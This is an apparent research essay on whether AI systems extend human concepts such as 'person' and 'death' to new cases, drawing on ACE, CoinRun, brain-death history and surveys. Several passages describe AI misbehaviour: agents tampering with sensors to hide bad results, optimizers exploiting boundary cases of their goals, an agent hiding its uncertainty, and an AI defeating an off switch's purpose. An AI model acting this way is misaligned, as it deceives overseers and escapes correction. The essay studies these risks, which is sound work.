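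Sometimes the structure of a problem determines which of two classifiers is right when they disagree, so nobody has to choose between them. Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on measurement tampering, where an AI agent may interfere with sensors to hide a bad result. In one dataset, the question is whether a diamond is still in its vault or the sensors merely report that it is. Agents in these datasets never tamper when the result is good, so wherever one classifier answers "yes" and the other "no", the right answer is "no". ACE came within one percentage point of the best existing method on this dataset and did worse than that method on another, made up of stories. Unlike the existing methods, ACE had no access to the sensor readings from the suspect cases.

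A similar rule might work for deletion, where the AI could refuse to delete a copy if any plausible candidate counts it as a person. No such rule works for dividing the region, because leaving out 999 people and halving the shares of 999 others are both serious errors.

### Armstrong's plan for value generalisation

Armstrong's programme for 2026 is to build a system that recognizes when a situation is new in a way that matters to its values, works out which concepts bear on it, and extends the values to reach a verdict with less and less human help. He expects each stage to be useful by itself. An AI that could only recognize such situations could stop when it should, and an AI that could also pick out the relevant concepts could ask people a sensible question.

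*Value generalisation 2* distinguishes three ways a system can extend a concept. In naive generalisation, the system applies its existing categories further. For example, a classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the wolf pictures. In guided generalisation, people watch the system and keep correcting it, so the judgment comes from them. Armstrong wants explicit generalisation, where the system has its own mechanism for extending concepts and its goals use that mechanism from the start. He thinks larger models might learn to work out what people would want without making it their goal.

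The ACE experiments provide the clearest results supporting this plan, but mainly for its middle stage. The researchers told ACE which levels or pictures came from the new setting, so it did not have to recognize anything as new. It also did not have to judge whether the novelty mattered. An AI in charge of a region's resources would constantly meet unfamiliar things, most of them irrelevant to anyone's interests, and would have to pick out the copied minds without being told which they were.

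A commenter on *Value generalisation 2* doubted that this requires a special mechanism. The commenter argued that models mainly need better information, because people who see a plucked chicken take in an enormous amount of evidence that it is a chicken, while a language model that reads "a featherless biped" gets about 83 bits. Armstrong replied that a system for describing scenes would help with the chicken but fail somewhere else. He cited self-driving cars, which he says still need human oversight because they cannot handle novel situations consistently. He conceded that both sides can cite the evidence as strong confirmation of their views.

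He also believes that, with a good theory of generalisation, developers could test and partly prove that an AI extends human values at least as well as any human would. Even a partial proof of this would be more useful than one for a fixed concept. But to test the claim, researchers need new cases with known answers. They could create some by keeping a familiar kind of case out of an AI's training, as Langosco and colleagues did with coins in unusual places, although this would be hard with a model trained on most published writing.

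### Training a model in a moral theory

*MoralReason* (An and Du, 2026) trained a language model to apply moral theories to scenarios it had not seen. It used 680 scenarios from an existing collection, in which human annotators had disagreed over two possible actions. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through each scenario as a utilitarian, who seeks the best outcome, as a deontologist, who follows duties, and as a virtue ethicist, who asks what a good person would do. The action it picked under each theory was treated as the correct answer for that theory.

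They then trained three copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, one for each theory. A copy earned 3 points for choosing the action labelled with its theory, lost 1 for choosing the other action, and lost 3 for an unclear answer. It could earn up to 2 more points by using words typical of its theory.

The utilitarian score rose from 0.207 to 0.964, a gain of 0.757, and the deontological score rose from 0.207 to 0.657, a gain of 0.450. Training for virtue ethics produced no gain over the original model's 0.586. These numbers are not shares of correct answers. If $s^f$ is roughly the share of scenarios in which the model chooses the action that theory $f$ recommends, the score is

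$$\tilde{s}^f = \frac{e^{s^f/\tau}}{\sum_{f'} e^{s^{f'}/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that controls how much the formula magnifies differences. After utilitarian training, the utilitarian score was 0.964 and the deontological score 0.014, a ratio of 69. The two shares must therefore have differed by $\tau \ln 69$, or about $4.2\tau$. Since they cannot differ by more than 1, $\tau$ is at most about 0.24, and if it is 0.1, the gap between the shares is only 42 percentage points.

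An and Du call the test scenarios out-of-distribution, but by this they mean only that the training and test sets do not overlap. They kept the 171 scenarios on which the three theories did not all agree, trained on the first 119 and tested on the last 50. These 50 come from the same collection as the training scenarios, have the same two-option format, and take their labels from the same AI, so they are new instances of familiar kinds of case. An and Du also report the best test score from any point in training, which favours the method, and the deontological model's score fell after its peak.

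The data may also contain a shortcut. Option A is the utilitarian choice in 58.5% of the 680 scenarios and the deontological choice in 74.7%. The difference is about 110 scenarios, all of which must be among the 171 where the theories disagree. So option B is the utilitarian choice in at least 64% of the 171, and option A is the deontological choice in at least 64%. In the examples that An and Du print, option A is often a refusal, such as refusing to kill a wounded enemy or to assist in a suicide, and option B is the act. A model that learned only to prefer acting to refusing would therefore look partly utilitarian, and one that learned to refuse would look partly deontological. Testing on scenarios in which refusing does the most good would show how much of the gain depends on this shortcut.

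Even a model that had truly learned utilitarianism could not use the theory alone to decide what to do about the copies. To produce the most good for the people in the region, it would first have to decide how many people there are, which the theory does not specify.

### Recognizing when to ask

A system that cannot reliably extend a concept could still recognize when it has reached the concept's limits. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, argues that training can never cover every situation and that some new situations are ambiguous regardless of training. A robot that learned to make coffee on an empty worktop cannot know whether it may break a vase placed there later. Plaut therefore wants systems to detect unfamiliar situations and act cautiously by asking for help or taking a safe fallback action.

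He and his colleagues tested this on the CoinRun agents that head for the wall. At each step, the agent could follow its own policy or hand over to an expert for the rest of the level, and they compared rules for when to hand over. An ensemble, which trains several networks and treats disagreement as a warning, did no better than handing over at random at the start of a level. Detectors that learn the boundary of familiar data and flag anything outside it did no better either. Two simple rules did best. One hands over when the probability of the agent's preferred move is low, and the other hands over with a fixed probability $q$ at each step.

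The second rule works because an agent that has gone past the coin stays in the level for a long time. The chance that it has asked within $t$ steps is

$$1 - (1-q)^t.$$

With $q = 0.002$, this is about 18% for a level that takes 100 steps and 86% for one that takes 1,000. In effect, the rule detects a lack of progress. Plaut points out that it succeeds only because reaching the wall is harmless in CoinRun. An AI that deletes a copy to free up hardware would finish in a moment, without a long delay that would give it a reason to ask.

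Plaut suspects that the detectors failed because a small yellow object in a new place is a much subtler change than those researchers normally use to develop detectors. The change from a person to her copy could be just as subtle, since the copy's messages would at first look exactly like hers. A detector might flag a new type of server but ignore the copy running on it.

Language models have some internal signal of uncertainty. Plaut and colleagues tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions from five datasets, and in both chat and base models the probability of the chosen answer helped to predict whether it was correct. Chat models' probabilities did not match how often their answers were correct. More capable chat models were no better in this respect, but their probabilities were more useful for telling correct answers from incorrect ones. However, the questions had objectively correct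 answers. A model's confidence about copies could instead reflect how uniformly its training texts treat them.

Models can also become more cautious when told to quit if they are unsure. In another of Plaut's projects, 12 models carried out 144 simulated tasks with tools, and an AI evaluator rated their safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. When the prompt instructed the models to quit if they could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information, safety rose by 0.40 on average and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Only mentioning that they could quit raised safety by 0.17. Plaut notes that the experiment had no prompt that urged safety without mentioning quitting, so the option to quit may not have caused the improvement. For the instruction to help, a model must also realize that consequences might be negative, and an AI that classes copies as files would not.

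### A theorem about asking for help

Plaut and colleagues also proved that an agent can learn safely by asking. Most theoretical guarantees for learning agents rely on the agent being able to try everything and recover from its errors. In Plaut's "Heaven or Hell" problem, one of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot find out which is which until it is too late to switch, so no method of trial and error can guarantee a good result.

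In their model, the agent can ask a mentor, who demonstrates what to do in the current situation. Let $R_T$ be the regret, which is the gap between the mentor's and the agent's expected total reward over $T$ steps, and let $Q_T$ be the number of times the agent asks. The theorem states that some algorithm achieves

$$\frac{R_T}{T} \to 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{Q_T}{T} \to 0$$

as $T$ grows, even when errors are irreparable and the agent can never start again. The algorithm mostly follows a standard learning method but asks for help when the current situation is too unlike those it has met.

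The result limits catastrophes as well as small errors. Suppose the agent has a probability $p$ of making an early mistake that loses it one unit of reward at every later step. Unless it does better than the mentor elsewhere, its regret is at least about $pT$, so $R_T/T$ can shrink to zero only if $p$ does. The agent may still ask many questions. If the number grew like the square root of $T$, the agent would ask 1,000 times in a million steps and 10,000 times in a hundred million.

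The most important assumption is local generalization, meaning that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, but less reliably the more they differ. The agent must also be able to calculate perfectly how similar two situations are, which Plaut calls unrealistic. It is unclear what this calculation should measure for the copies. If similarity depends on memories and conversation, a copy is very close to the woman, and the agent will treat the copy as it treats her, without asking. If similarity depends on hardware and file formats, a copy is very close to an ordinary backup, and the agent will delete the copy without asking. The agent will stop and ask only if the measure places copies far from both, and whoever designs that measure must already know which differences matter.

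The theorem also requires that the set of possible rules for acting well be limited enough in complexity that it cannot fit every conceivable sequence of verdicts. This is plausible if people judge new kinds of mind by a few principles, but less so if they draw fresh distinctions each time. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so an agent whose mentor counts bodies would learn to give the copies nothing and still do nearly as well as possible by the theorem's measure. The theorem does not address whether people could give a good answer about copies. The proof also assumes that the agent follows the algorithm, and Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably hide its uncertainty. He intends the approach for training agents, not for catching dishonest ones.

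Liaw and Plaut's second theorem covers the case where there is no mentor. The agent can abstain by taking a fallback action that always earns zero. Committing to its own policy earns a positive reward in fully familiar situations but may be disastrous in unfamiliar ones. The theorem assumes that the reward for committing changes gradually with distance from the familiar. For example, if the reward is 1 in the most familiar situation and falls by at most 2 per unit of distance, committing is safe up to a distance of 0.5. The algorithm explores outwards from the familiar and abstains beyond a certain radius. Its total shortfall against the best possible policy again grows more slowly than the number of steps.

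These assumptions fit the copies badly. Deleting a stored file that has never run may harm nobody, while deleting it a moment after it starts to run may kill someone, so the action's value could drop abruptly between two very similar cases. The theorem also assumes that situations are drawn independently from one distribution, but allowing the first copy would change which situations arise afterwards. And there may be no fallback with a value of zero. The AI could leave the region undivided and keep every copy running until it knew more, but 1,000 people would have to wait for their shares, and the copies would be using hardware that some of those people might need.

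## Historical and survey evidence on how people extend their own concepts

In the last step of ACE, the method that separated "get the coin" from "go right" in CoinRun, a person picks the candidate that people meant. This works for the coin because the designers already knew what they wanted, but a person can do the same for copied minds only if our concept of a person already contains an answer for them. In one well-documented case from medicine, people had used a concept for thousands of years, then met a situation where they didn't agree on how it applied and had to decide.

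### Two signs of death that came apart

*Defining Death Anew*, a history of the American debates, notes that until the middle of the twentieth century, the failure of either circulation or brain function inevitably led to the failure of the other. The brain dies without blood, and without the brain, breathing stops and the heart soon does too. Doctors therefore had no need to ask which failure constituted death, and they mostly relied on heartbeat and breathing to determine it. *Circulatory Arrest, Brain Arrest and Death Determination* traces the special standing of the heartbeat to William Harvey's discovery of circulation in 1628 and Laennec's stethoscope of 1816. Black's Law Dictionary, a standard American reference, defined death as a total stoppage of the circulation, with the end of breathing and pulse as a consequence.

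In the 1950s and 1960s, two machines made it possible for the heart or the brain to stop without the other soon failing too. A mechanical ventilator can keep a patient breathing after the brain has stopped controlling breathing, so the heart keeps beating. A heart-lung machine circulates blood while the heart is stopped for surgery, so the brain survives.

The heart-lung machine caused little dispute about death. A patient whose heart stops for an hour during surgery wakes up afterwards, and few people would say that she had died. Patients on ventilators were harder to classify. In 1959, the French doctors Mollaret and Goulon described a state they called *coma dépassé*, or "beyond coma". The patient's heart still beats, but according to *Brain death*, a clinical overview that summarizes their account, the patient is comatose, cannot breathe unaided, and has no brainstem reflexes or measurable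 electrical activity in the brain.

*Reperfusion Strategies in Donation After Circulatory Death Heart Transplantation* describes such a case, the first human heart transplant, which Christiaan Barnard performed in South Africa in December 1967. The donor was a young woman with a fatal head injury. No country had a law on brain death, so the doctors turned off her ventilator, waited for her heart to stop, and waited five more minutes before the medical examiner pronounced her dead. Barnard's assistants then quickly connected her to a heart-lung machine. She died after the doctors turned off the ventilator if death is when the heart stops, but she may have been dead before they brought her to the operating theatre if death is when the brain stops working.

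### The 1968 committee and the laws that followed

Eight months later, a Harvard Medical School committee published *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968). It gave its primary purpose as defining irreversible coma as "a new criterion for death", for two reasons. Better resuscitation sometimes left a patient with a beating heart and a destroyed brain, which burdened the patient, the family and hospitals short of beds. Obsolete criteria for death could also cause controversy over obtaining organs for transplantation.

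The committee's tests looked for a patient who did not respond to anything, did not move or breathe, and had no reflexes. Doctors were to confirm the result with an electrical recording of the brain if they had the equipment. *Neuroscience and Brain Death Controversies* objects that the committee supplied tests without the concept behind them. The committee wrote that an organ that can never work again is dead for all practical purposes, but this does not explain why the death of one organ is the death of the whole organism.

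American law adopted the new criterion without dropping the old one. Under the Uniform Determination of Death Act of 1981, a person is dead once either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain have irreversibly stopped. According to *What happens in the brain when we die?*, all 50 states now treat brain death as legal death. The Act left the choice of tests to "accepted medical standards," which it did not define (*Role of Clinical and Multimodality Neuroimaging in the Evaluation of Brain Death*, 2024). Neurologists published standards in 1995 and revised them in 2010 and 2023.

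Since 1991, New Jersey has not allowed doctors to declare death by brain criteria if this would violate the patient's religious beliefs. In December 2013, doctors in California declared Jahi McMath, a 13-year-old girl, brain dead after complications from surgery. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where she remained on a ventilator as a living patient until June 2018. California had already issued a death certificate, so for more than four years she was legally dead in California and alive in New Jersey.

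People still disagree about brain death. In the Harvard Gazette's *Harvard ethicist Robert Truog on why brain death remains controversial* (2018), Truog says it is not entirely intuitive that someone who will never wake up is dead. *Brain-Dead Patients are not Cadavers* argues that Muslim communities should revise the definition, and that its Western version has served to increase the supply of organs. It also cites Wijdicks, a historian of the committee, who concluded that transplantation was not the main motive. De Georgia's *History of brain death as death* concludes that doctors throughout the world widely accept brain death but that many of the controversies remain unsettled.

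The history of brain death makes it harder to say what an AI should match. After half a century of reflection, most institutions accept brain death as death, but a sizeable minority of people do not, and the institutions came to agree while hospitals needed beds and surgeons needed organs. People might decide whether copied minds are persons under similar conditions. If hardware were scarce, it would be convenient to rule that they are not, and later generations might endorse that ruling partly because they had grown up with it.

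### What an inspector could have found in 1940

Suppose an inspector in 1940 had a present-day neural network that classifies people as living or dead, and wanted to certify that its concept of death matched the human one. The network might have learned any of at least three concepts: the heart has stopped for some minutes, the blood has stopped circulating, or the brain has permanently stopped working.

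| Patient | Heartbeat concept | Circulation concept | Brain concept | What people decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dies at home in 1940 | dead | dead | dead | dead |
| Surgeon stops the heart for an hour; a machine moves the blood | dead | alive | alive | alive |
| Ventilator supports breathing; the brain will never work again | alive | alive | dead | dead in American law, still disputed |

In 1940, only the kind of case in the first row existed. Whichever concept the network held, the inspector could have checked 3,000 patients, found no mismatch, and used the 3/n rule to report an error rate below 0.1%.

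The inspector could have removed the information about the pulse from the network's activations to find out whether it relied on the pulse. But this would not have shown which of the three concepts the network was using the pulse to detect, because a pulse was good evidence for all three. Even a doctor who believed that death was the end of the brain would have felt the patient's wrist, because in 1940 a missing pulse meant that the brain was lost too.

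Even then, the inspector could detect some wrong concepts. Iron lungs had kept paralysed patients breathing since the late 1920s, and many of those patients were awake and talking. A network that equated death with the inability to breathe unaided would have classed them as dead. The inspector could catch this error because doctors had already seen such patients and nobody doubted that they were alive.

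An imaginative inspector could also have described the ventilator patient to the network and asked for a verdict. Scoring the answer would have required a human verdict, and someone who consulted Black's Law Dictionary would have marked "alive" as correct. Forty-one years later, the Act made "dead" the legally correct answer. The dictionary's definition was clear, but people wrote it before they had to choose between circulation and the brain, and it did not bind them when they did.

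### Why concepts leave cases open

In his 1945 essay "Verifiability", the philosopher Friedrich Waismann used the term "open texture" for the possibility that unforeseen cases will arise, however exactly people define a word for the cases they know. He imagined a creature that looks, speaks and behaves like a man but is only a hand's breadth or so tall. Our rules for the word "man" do not settle whether to call it one, because nobody made them with such a creature in mind. Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Heap" is vague because people already disagree about small piles of sand, and they could end the disagreement by agreeing on a number of grains.

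Death illustrates the difference. In 1940, doctors could have removed some vagueness by agreeing how many minutes without a pulse made someone dead. That rule would have been exact, but they would not have been bound to apply it to the ventilator patient. Similarly, a law that defined a person as a living human from birth to death would be precise enough for a census, but people could reasonably reject it once a scanned mind asked for its share of the region.

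Philosophers of technology have since studied how inventions challenge existing concepts. Jeroen Hopster and Guido Löhr call this conceptual disruption and distinguish three forms. In a conceptual gap, people lack a suitable concept for something new. In an overlap, more than one concept seems to apply, as "living" and "dead" both seemed to apply to a warm patient with no brain function. In a misalignment, an existing concept applies but no longer fits people's other values. Counting persons by bodies might produce a misalignment when applied to copies of people, because it gives a clear answer that many could find cruel.

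Hopster and Löhr argue that when people adjust a concept after a disruption, they usually aim to preserve its functions rather than improve the concept. The concept of death was used to decide when doctors could stop treatment, when a family could hold a funeral and when heirs could inherit. Before ventilators, one event settled all three questions. Afterwards, a society could have let doctors turn off the ventilator without calling the patient dead, and part of the dispute has been about whether it should have.

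People also use the concept "person" to settle several different questions, and they might count copies differently for each. They might decide that nobody may delete a copy of the woman against its will, but that all 1,000 copies share one vote and one claim to the region. An AI that applied one certified concept of a person to every question would then get at least one of these wrong, even if humans also use that concept. Carlsmith doubts that there is always a single correct way to extend a concept, and this doubt applies to each use of "person" separately.

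### Surveys on minds that are not biological

People have begun to form opinions about a case that has not yet arisen, in which AI systems might have experiences, and about what would follow if they did. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 825 US adults, chosen to be nationally representative, and 582 AI researchers who had published at leading venues, all in May 2024. The survey defined subjective experience as having a first-person point of view, with perceptions and with feelings such as pleasure and pain.

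| | US public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median probability that such AI systems existed in 2024 | 5% | 1% |
| Median probability that they will exist by 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| Median probability that they will exist by 2100 | 60% | 70% |
| Agree that they should have computing rights, such as access to energy | 49% | 35% |
| Agree that developers should never build them | 41% | 17% |
| Agree that they are more dangerous to humanity than other AI | 59% | 46% |

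Strong majorities in both groups agreed that AI systems with subjective experience should have responsibilities, such as treating others well and answering for their actions. More people agreed than disagreed that such systems deserve some protections, including legal protection. Support was lowest for autonomy, citizenship, voting and computing rights. Respondents favoured protecting these systems much less than protecting animals or the environment, and about as much as protecting businesses. Both groups were largely divided on whether to protect the systems' welfare for its own sake.

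An AI that asked the public how to treat digital minds would therefore be told that they should have duties and few political rights. These answers are weak evidence of what people would endorse on reflection. Most respondents had probably thought little about the subject, and Dreksler and colleagues list this as a reason to doubt that the answers are stable. Members of the public spent a median of 18 minutes on the whole survey. Only 6.2% of the researchers who received the invitation took part. The invitation said only that the survey was about AI, so interest in AI consciousness should not have been their reason for taking part.

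Framing changed some answers considerably. Some respondents estimated the probability that AI with subjective experience would exist by given dates. For 2100, the median was 60% among the public and 70% among researchers. Others named the year in which the probability would reach 90%, and the median was 2075 for the public and 2100 for researchers, which implies a probability of at least 90% by 2100 in both groups. Dreksler and colleagues suspect the second question produced higher estimates because it had no "never" option, so respondents who thought such systems impossible still had to enter a year. In continuous forecasts fitted to each person's answers, the date at which the probability reached 50% did not differ significantly between the framings, so the effect was mainly on the extremes.

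The wording of a question may also affect the answers. Dreksler and colleagues report that people may be more sceptical about AI experience if the question emphasizes pleasure and pain. An earlier survey by Anthis and colleagues, which asked about "sentient" AI, found majority support for a ban, while Dreksler and colleagues' survey did not. A pollster asking about the woman's copies could get different results by describing them as running programs, as exact duplicates or as people who fear deletion. If inspectors scored an AI against such a poll, the score would depend partly on the pollster's wording.

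Expertise shifted the answers too. Most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge or to write complex books, but most of the researchers did not think this of any task on the list. Many laypeople would therefore count a copied mind that wrote novels as conscious for a reason that most AI researchers reject. The two groups agreed more closely on how sure they would need to be before giving an AI some moral consideration, with medians of 67% for the public and 65% for researchers. The standard deviation was nearly 30 percentage points in each group, though, so an AI that followed the median would be too cautious for many people and too reckless for many others.

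None of these questions concerned copies of human minds. Respondents may feel differently about a being that remembers growing up in their town than about a chatbot, so the percentages can't be applied to copies. No survey from 2024 to 2026 seems to have asked how many shares a woman and her 999 copies should receive. Even if one had, an evenly divided result would give inspectors no verdict to compare with the AI's. Comparisons of moral verdicts have also found that models differ most from people on questions that divide people.

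### Models that learned only from old text

Inspectors cannot wait until people have extended "person", but they could test whether a model with an old concept extends it as people later did. The test would need a model trained only on text from before the extension, and researchers have recently built several models trained only on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of English text published before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and a training cutoff of 1913. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese.

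Nobody seems to have published a test of whether such a model's concepts extend the way people's later did. Most existing tests instead check that the model knows nothing about later events. The TypewriterLM researchers, for example, compiled 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025 to find out where the model's knowledge stops. *Chronologic* (2026) measures how well models represent the past, including the style of a given decade. Talkie did only modestly well on style.

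*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) came somewhat closer by comparing Talkie's moral verdicts with old opinion polls. The study had Talkie complete unfinished sentences, such as one about a wife who takes paid work although her husband earns enough for both of them, and took the majority verdict from 25 answers to each. Talkie's verdict matched the public's on five of the eight topics from Gallup polls, and coin tosses would do at least that well 36% of the time. The polls date from 1936 or later, because no earlier ones exist, but the researchers chose questions that made sense in 1930 and dropped or rewrote any that depended on later events. The cases were therefore all familiar to the model's period.

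*ProgressGym* (2024) compared models representing each century from the 13th to the 21st. The models remained very similar on one group of moral measures, based on Moral Foundations Theory, even though slavery and the legal position of women changed enormously in that time. People's basic concerns may have stayed stable while the way they applied them changed, and how people apply their concerns is what matters for unprecedented cases. Alternatively, the measure may be too coarse to detect the change.

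The nearest thing to a test of how people extend concepts concerns the meanings of words. In *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained small models on text from five periods between 1750 and 1940, using only 10 million tokens for each. They then removed the final word from example sentences in the Oxford English Dictionary and recorded how highly each model ranked it. One sentence described people with nowhere to go who had reached "the end of the line". The model for 1750–1820 ranked "line" 14th, although the dictionary dates this figurative use to 1948 and the exact phrase did not occur in the training text. Fittschen and colleagues suggest that older uses, such as the end of a family line, had prepared the way for it.

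A model can sometimes predict how speakers will extend a word, but this is one example that the researchers picked out, and predicting a word is easier than deciding whom it covers. They also discount some apparent successes. The same model ranked "silver" fairly high for a team that won "three gold and a", long before people said "silver" for a silver medal, but the word "gold" makes "silver" easy to guess.

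Their most instructive example is "cholera", which names a disease of pigs in a sentence from 1837. The model for 1750–1820 ranked the word about 12th among its guesses, while the model for 1910–1940 did not place it in its first hundred. In the earlier period, people used "cholera" for various illnesses with similar symptoms, in animals as well as humans. Later they reserved it for the disease caused by one bacterium. Someone who certified a model's concept of cholera in 1820 would have certified a wider concept than the one people ended up with.

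The concepts of cholera and death changed for different reasons. Doctors who narrowed "cholera" had found a bacterium, and a mind with a good enough model of disease might have predicted where they would draw the line. No such discovery about ventilator patients led to the change in "death". Both sides can agree on every fact about the heart and the brain and still disagree on whether the patient is dead. Copied minds may raise both kinds of question. Scientists might discover whether a copy has experiences, but no experiment would show whether 999 copies of one claimant deserve 999 shares.

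Researchers could now test the concept of death by describing a ventilator patient to Talkie in the vocabulary of 1930. They could describe a man whose brain an accident has destroyed and whose heart beats only because a machine like an iron lung keeps him breathing, and ask whether he is alive. They could also test other concepts that people later extended, such as "search". The US Supreme Court held in 1928 that tapping a telephone line without entering the house was not a search, and it abandoned this view in 1967. Talkie has a modern twin with the same design but trained on web text, so researchers could compare the two to check how much of any result came from knowledge of later events.

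Several things could spoil the experiment. Talkie's filter let some later text through, and the model can give details about the Second World War and the United Nations, so it might also have learned something about brain death. Levine and colleagues used modern Claude models to help train the conversational version, so the untuned version is the safer choice, but it is sensitive to wording. When Yakura and colleagues asked it about a woman ending a pregnancy, its answers treated this as childbirth until they added "deliberately".

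A good score would still need careful interpretation, because people disagree about some of the cases. If Talkie answered that the ventilator patient was dead, its answer would match American law but conflict with New Jersey's treatment of Jahi McMath. The answer that he was alive would match the dictionary of its day and the view of people who reject brain death now. Researchers would learn most from a larger set of cases on which later generations reached a firm consensus, such as the patient on the heart-lung machine. If a model trained on text up to 1930 got nearly all of these right, inspectors would have the first direct evidence that a concept learned from old text can anticipate how people extend it.

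## Arguments about how exact the match must be

Even if an AI applied 99 out of 100 concepts to new cases as later generations will, it would get some cases wrong. Researchers disagree about how much this would matter. Some think a powerful AI would sooner or later exploit almost any difference between its concept of human interests and ours, so a certificate that the two match would be of little use unless the match were nearly perfect. Others think an AI could be safe with slightly different concepts, much as people live safely among neighbours who draw some moral lines differently.

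### How a search finds the boundary cases

Yudkowsky made an early version of the argument that the match must be nearly perfect in a debate with Bill Hibbard that began in 2006. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a post that criticizes arguments of this kind, quotes his example of a neural network that has learned to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones. Yudkowsky asked how the network would classify a tiny picture of a smiley face. If it classified the picture as smiling, an AI that used the network to count smiles and tried to maximize the count would do better by printing smiley faces than by making people happy, because printing them takes far fewer resources.

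Carlsmith describes a more general form of the argument. According to Yudkowsky, we could not even build an AI that maximizes paperclips if we tried. Its search for more paperclips would lead it to boundary cases, objects that it counts as paperclips but we do not. Making the AI ask us whether each object is a paperclip would not help, because the AI would then find boundary cases of "ask", "us" and "say yes".

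How likely this is depends on how hard the AI searches. Suppose that one option in a million is a boundary case, and that boundary cases score highest on the AI's concept because they are so cheap. An AI that examines $N$ options and takes the one with the highest score will choose a boundary case with probability

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^N.$$

If one option in a million is a boundary case, the chance that a set of options includes at least one is about 0.1% for a thousand options, 63% for a million and more than 99.99% for ten million. Inspectors who tested 3,000 options at random would have only a 0.3% chance of seeing one.

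In the region of space, the AI's goal might be to give as many people as possible a pleasant life, and it might count each stream of experience as a person. An ordinary human needs a home and food, a copy of the woman needs only some hardware, and a reduced copy that relives one pleasant afternoon forever would need even less. The AI would fill the region with these reduced copies if its concept allowed them, and otherwise with whatever it did allow that needed the fewest resources.

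Yudkowsky has written that he would accept any method, however imperfect, that gave a significant chance of survivors. He claims that even this much is very hard to achieve when a strong optimizer has a slightly wrong goal.

### Armstrong's claim that no method escapes

Armstrong reaches a similar conclusion from his view that nobody can define our values for all possible futures. He argues that an AI with a goal will tend toward situations where the definitions fail, and that its score can rise there while the result gets worse for us.

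One of Armstrong's examples is an AI that runs a company and has learned to maximize the share price. It makes semi-sentient teddy bears, partly from cloned human brain tissue, and gives prototypes to shareholders. The government bans the bears and the company closes, but the shareholders now own the only bears, which bring them status and prove to be good companions. Armstrong designed the story to be neither clearly good nor clearly bad, and he himself felt he needed more information and time to think. He adds that our eventual judgment may depend on which analogy occurs to us first.

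Other safety methods, which limit what an AI does instead of giving it our values, can face the same problem. Armstrong has worked on several, including one that makes an AI indifferent to whether people switch it off. Such an AI would not stop anyone from pressing the off switch, but it might melt the switch down to make a commemorative coin. To prevent this, the AI would have to understand what the switch is for and protect that purpose in situations nobody had listed. An AI that can only answer questions from inside a sealed computer avoids some of these difficulties, but he thinks it can safely answer only very narrow questions. *Value generalisation theory of change* concludes that researchers probably cannot divide alignment into simpler problems, and that an AI's ability to extend values is therefore necessary.

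Developers could also combine several imperfect methods, a strategy known as defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether alignment techniques fail independently or together. Suppose three safeguards each fail in one unprecedented case in ten. All three would fail together in one case in a thousand if their failures were independent, but in one in ten if the same cases defeated them all. Armstrong's argument gives reason to expect that many failures would coincide. A probe for harm, a rule against killing people and a panel of human reviewers could all miss the deletion of a copy if each relied on a concept of a person that excluded copies.

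This argument supports the claim that an AI must extend some values acceptably, but it does not show that the match must be nearly perfect. Armstrong himself expects partial progress to make other methods work better. He has also suggested that imperfect ways of extending values to a new setting can complement one another, since one set of moral principles may settle a case that another does not address.

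### Only as much optimization as the AI applies

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith accepts that values can be fragile and that extreme optimization for long-term goals that are not exactly right would produce a world with roughly no value for us. He objects that nobody should build an AI to optimize this way. Yudkowsky uses the term "sovereign" for an AI that people could safely leave to optimize all the galaxies without human correction. Carlsmith instead wants AIs that follow instructions, let people correct them or shut them down, and do not seize power. He argues that the concepts guiding such an AI have to withstand only the optimization it will actually apply to them at its level of ability.

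How an AI uses a concept also affects how much it strains that concept. Carlsmith's example is an AI that checks whether each action involves lying and rejects it if so. This AI is not trying to be as honest as possible, so it has no reason to look for strange cases of honesty. In the calculation above, suppose that one option in ten is acceptable and the AI takes the first one that passes its check. The chance that it picks a boundary case is then about one in 100,000, however many options exist.

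Carlsmith compares an AI whose concept of human interests does not exactly match ours to an image classifier. People can construct pictures that fool the classifier but not a human, so it evidently does not recognize cats as we do. It can still be reliable enough on new photographs to be useful. He adds that an AI that might destroy the world would have to meet a far higher standard.

The image classifier, however, has no other goal that favours images it mistakes for cats. An AI usually checks its actions while pursuing another goal, which can lead it to the gaps in its concepts. Researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbour problem, because when a rule blocks an AI's best plan, the AI tends to choose the most similar plan that the rule allows. For example, an AI might have to free up as much hardware as possible without killing anyone. If its concept of killing does not cover copies,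 and deleting copies frees the most hardware, it will delete them. The probability of a mistake is again that of the AI that picks the highest-scoring option, not one in 100,000.

Carlsmith considers this one of the two biggest problems for the kind of AI he wants. The other is how much weight to give a rule. If a rule against lying has too little weight, the AI will break it when the reward is large enough. If the weight is unlimited, the AI may be so careful to avoid any chance of lying that it does nothing useful. He would rely partly on restricting what the AI can do, so that a gap in its concepts leaves the AI fewer dangerous options.

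### Why most mistakes need not be fatal

Carlsmith also thinks many philosophical mistakes would be tolerable. He separates AIs that go rogue from AIs that merely do a task badly. An AI doesn't need sophisticated philosophy to recognize that killing everyone, escaping from the developers' computers or lying about its motives is unacceptable. People often disagree about subtler questions, such as whether a remark was dishonest or whether a fetus is a person. Some of them must be wrong, and their mistakes can be harmful, but the mistakes are existential only if they lead us permanently down the wrong path.

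His point that borderline cases often matter less is also somewhat reassuring. It holds for a program that imitates only the woman's handwriting, because such a program lacks nearly everything that makes people care about her, but it does not hold for a complete copy of her.

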